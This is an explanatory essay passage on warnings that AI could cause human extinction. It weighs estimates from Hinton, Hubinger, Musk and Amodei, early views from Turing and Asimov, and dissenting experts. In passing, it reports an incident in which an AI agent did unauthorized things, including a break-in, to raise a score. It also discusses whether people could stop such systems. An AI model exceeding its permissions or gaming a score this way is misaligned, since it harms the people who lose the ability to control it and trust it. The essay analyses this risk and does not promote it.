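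### Warnings of extinction

The most severe warnings are about AI systems that do not yet exist, and they predate the evidence from tests. Gent's histories for Live Science cover the period when these warnings developed. His history of robotics starts with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, which come from a 1942 short story. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being, and Asimov based many of his plots on ways the laws could go wrong. Gent's history of AI runs from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence to the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The timeline stops about six months before the extinction statement of May 2023.

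Since then, several prominent people have estimated the risk. Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds above 10% within the next decade, and Elon Musk has put them at up to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance of things going very badly, a broader outcome that includes disasters people would survive.

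Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming than Hinton's, which would come to roughly 3% to 7% per decade if the risk were spread evenly over the 30 years. None of these figures come from a record of similar events, as an insurer's estimate of car accidents does. Each reflects a person's judgment about whether developers will build systems far more capable than people, whether some of these systems will pursue harmful aims, and whether anybody will be able to stop them. The Hugging Face incident is evidence about the second of these steps, because a capable agent did serious unauthorized things for the sake of a score. It provides much less evidence about the last step, since people discovered the break-in and could respond.

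Other experts reject the warning. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, The Conversation put that question to five experts, and three said no. Five people chosen by an editor are too few to show what the field thinks. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how far apart they are, because someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably answer either way. The piece still helps balance the warnings from famous names, and it confirms that there is no consensus on whether or how AI could cause extinction.

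Many people took Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or a deliberate attempt to make Anthropic's technology seem powerful, weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios pointed out that influential figures in AI had said much the same for years, so he is unlikely to have invented the worry for the offering. A financial motive could still affect which warnings a company allows its staff to publish. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, under control. That is better evidence than his percentage because it concerns the present, he is well placed to know it, and it doesn't flatter his employer.
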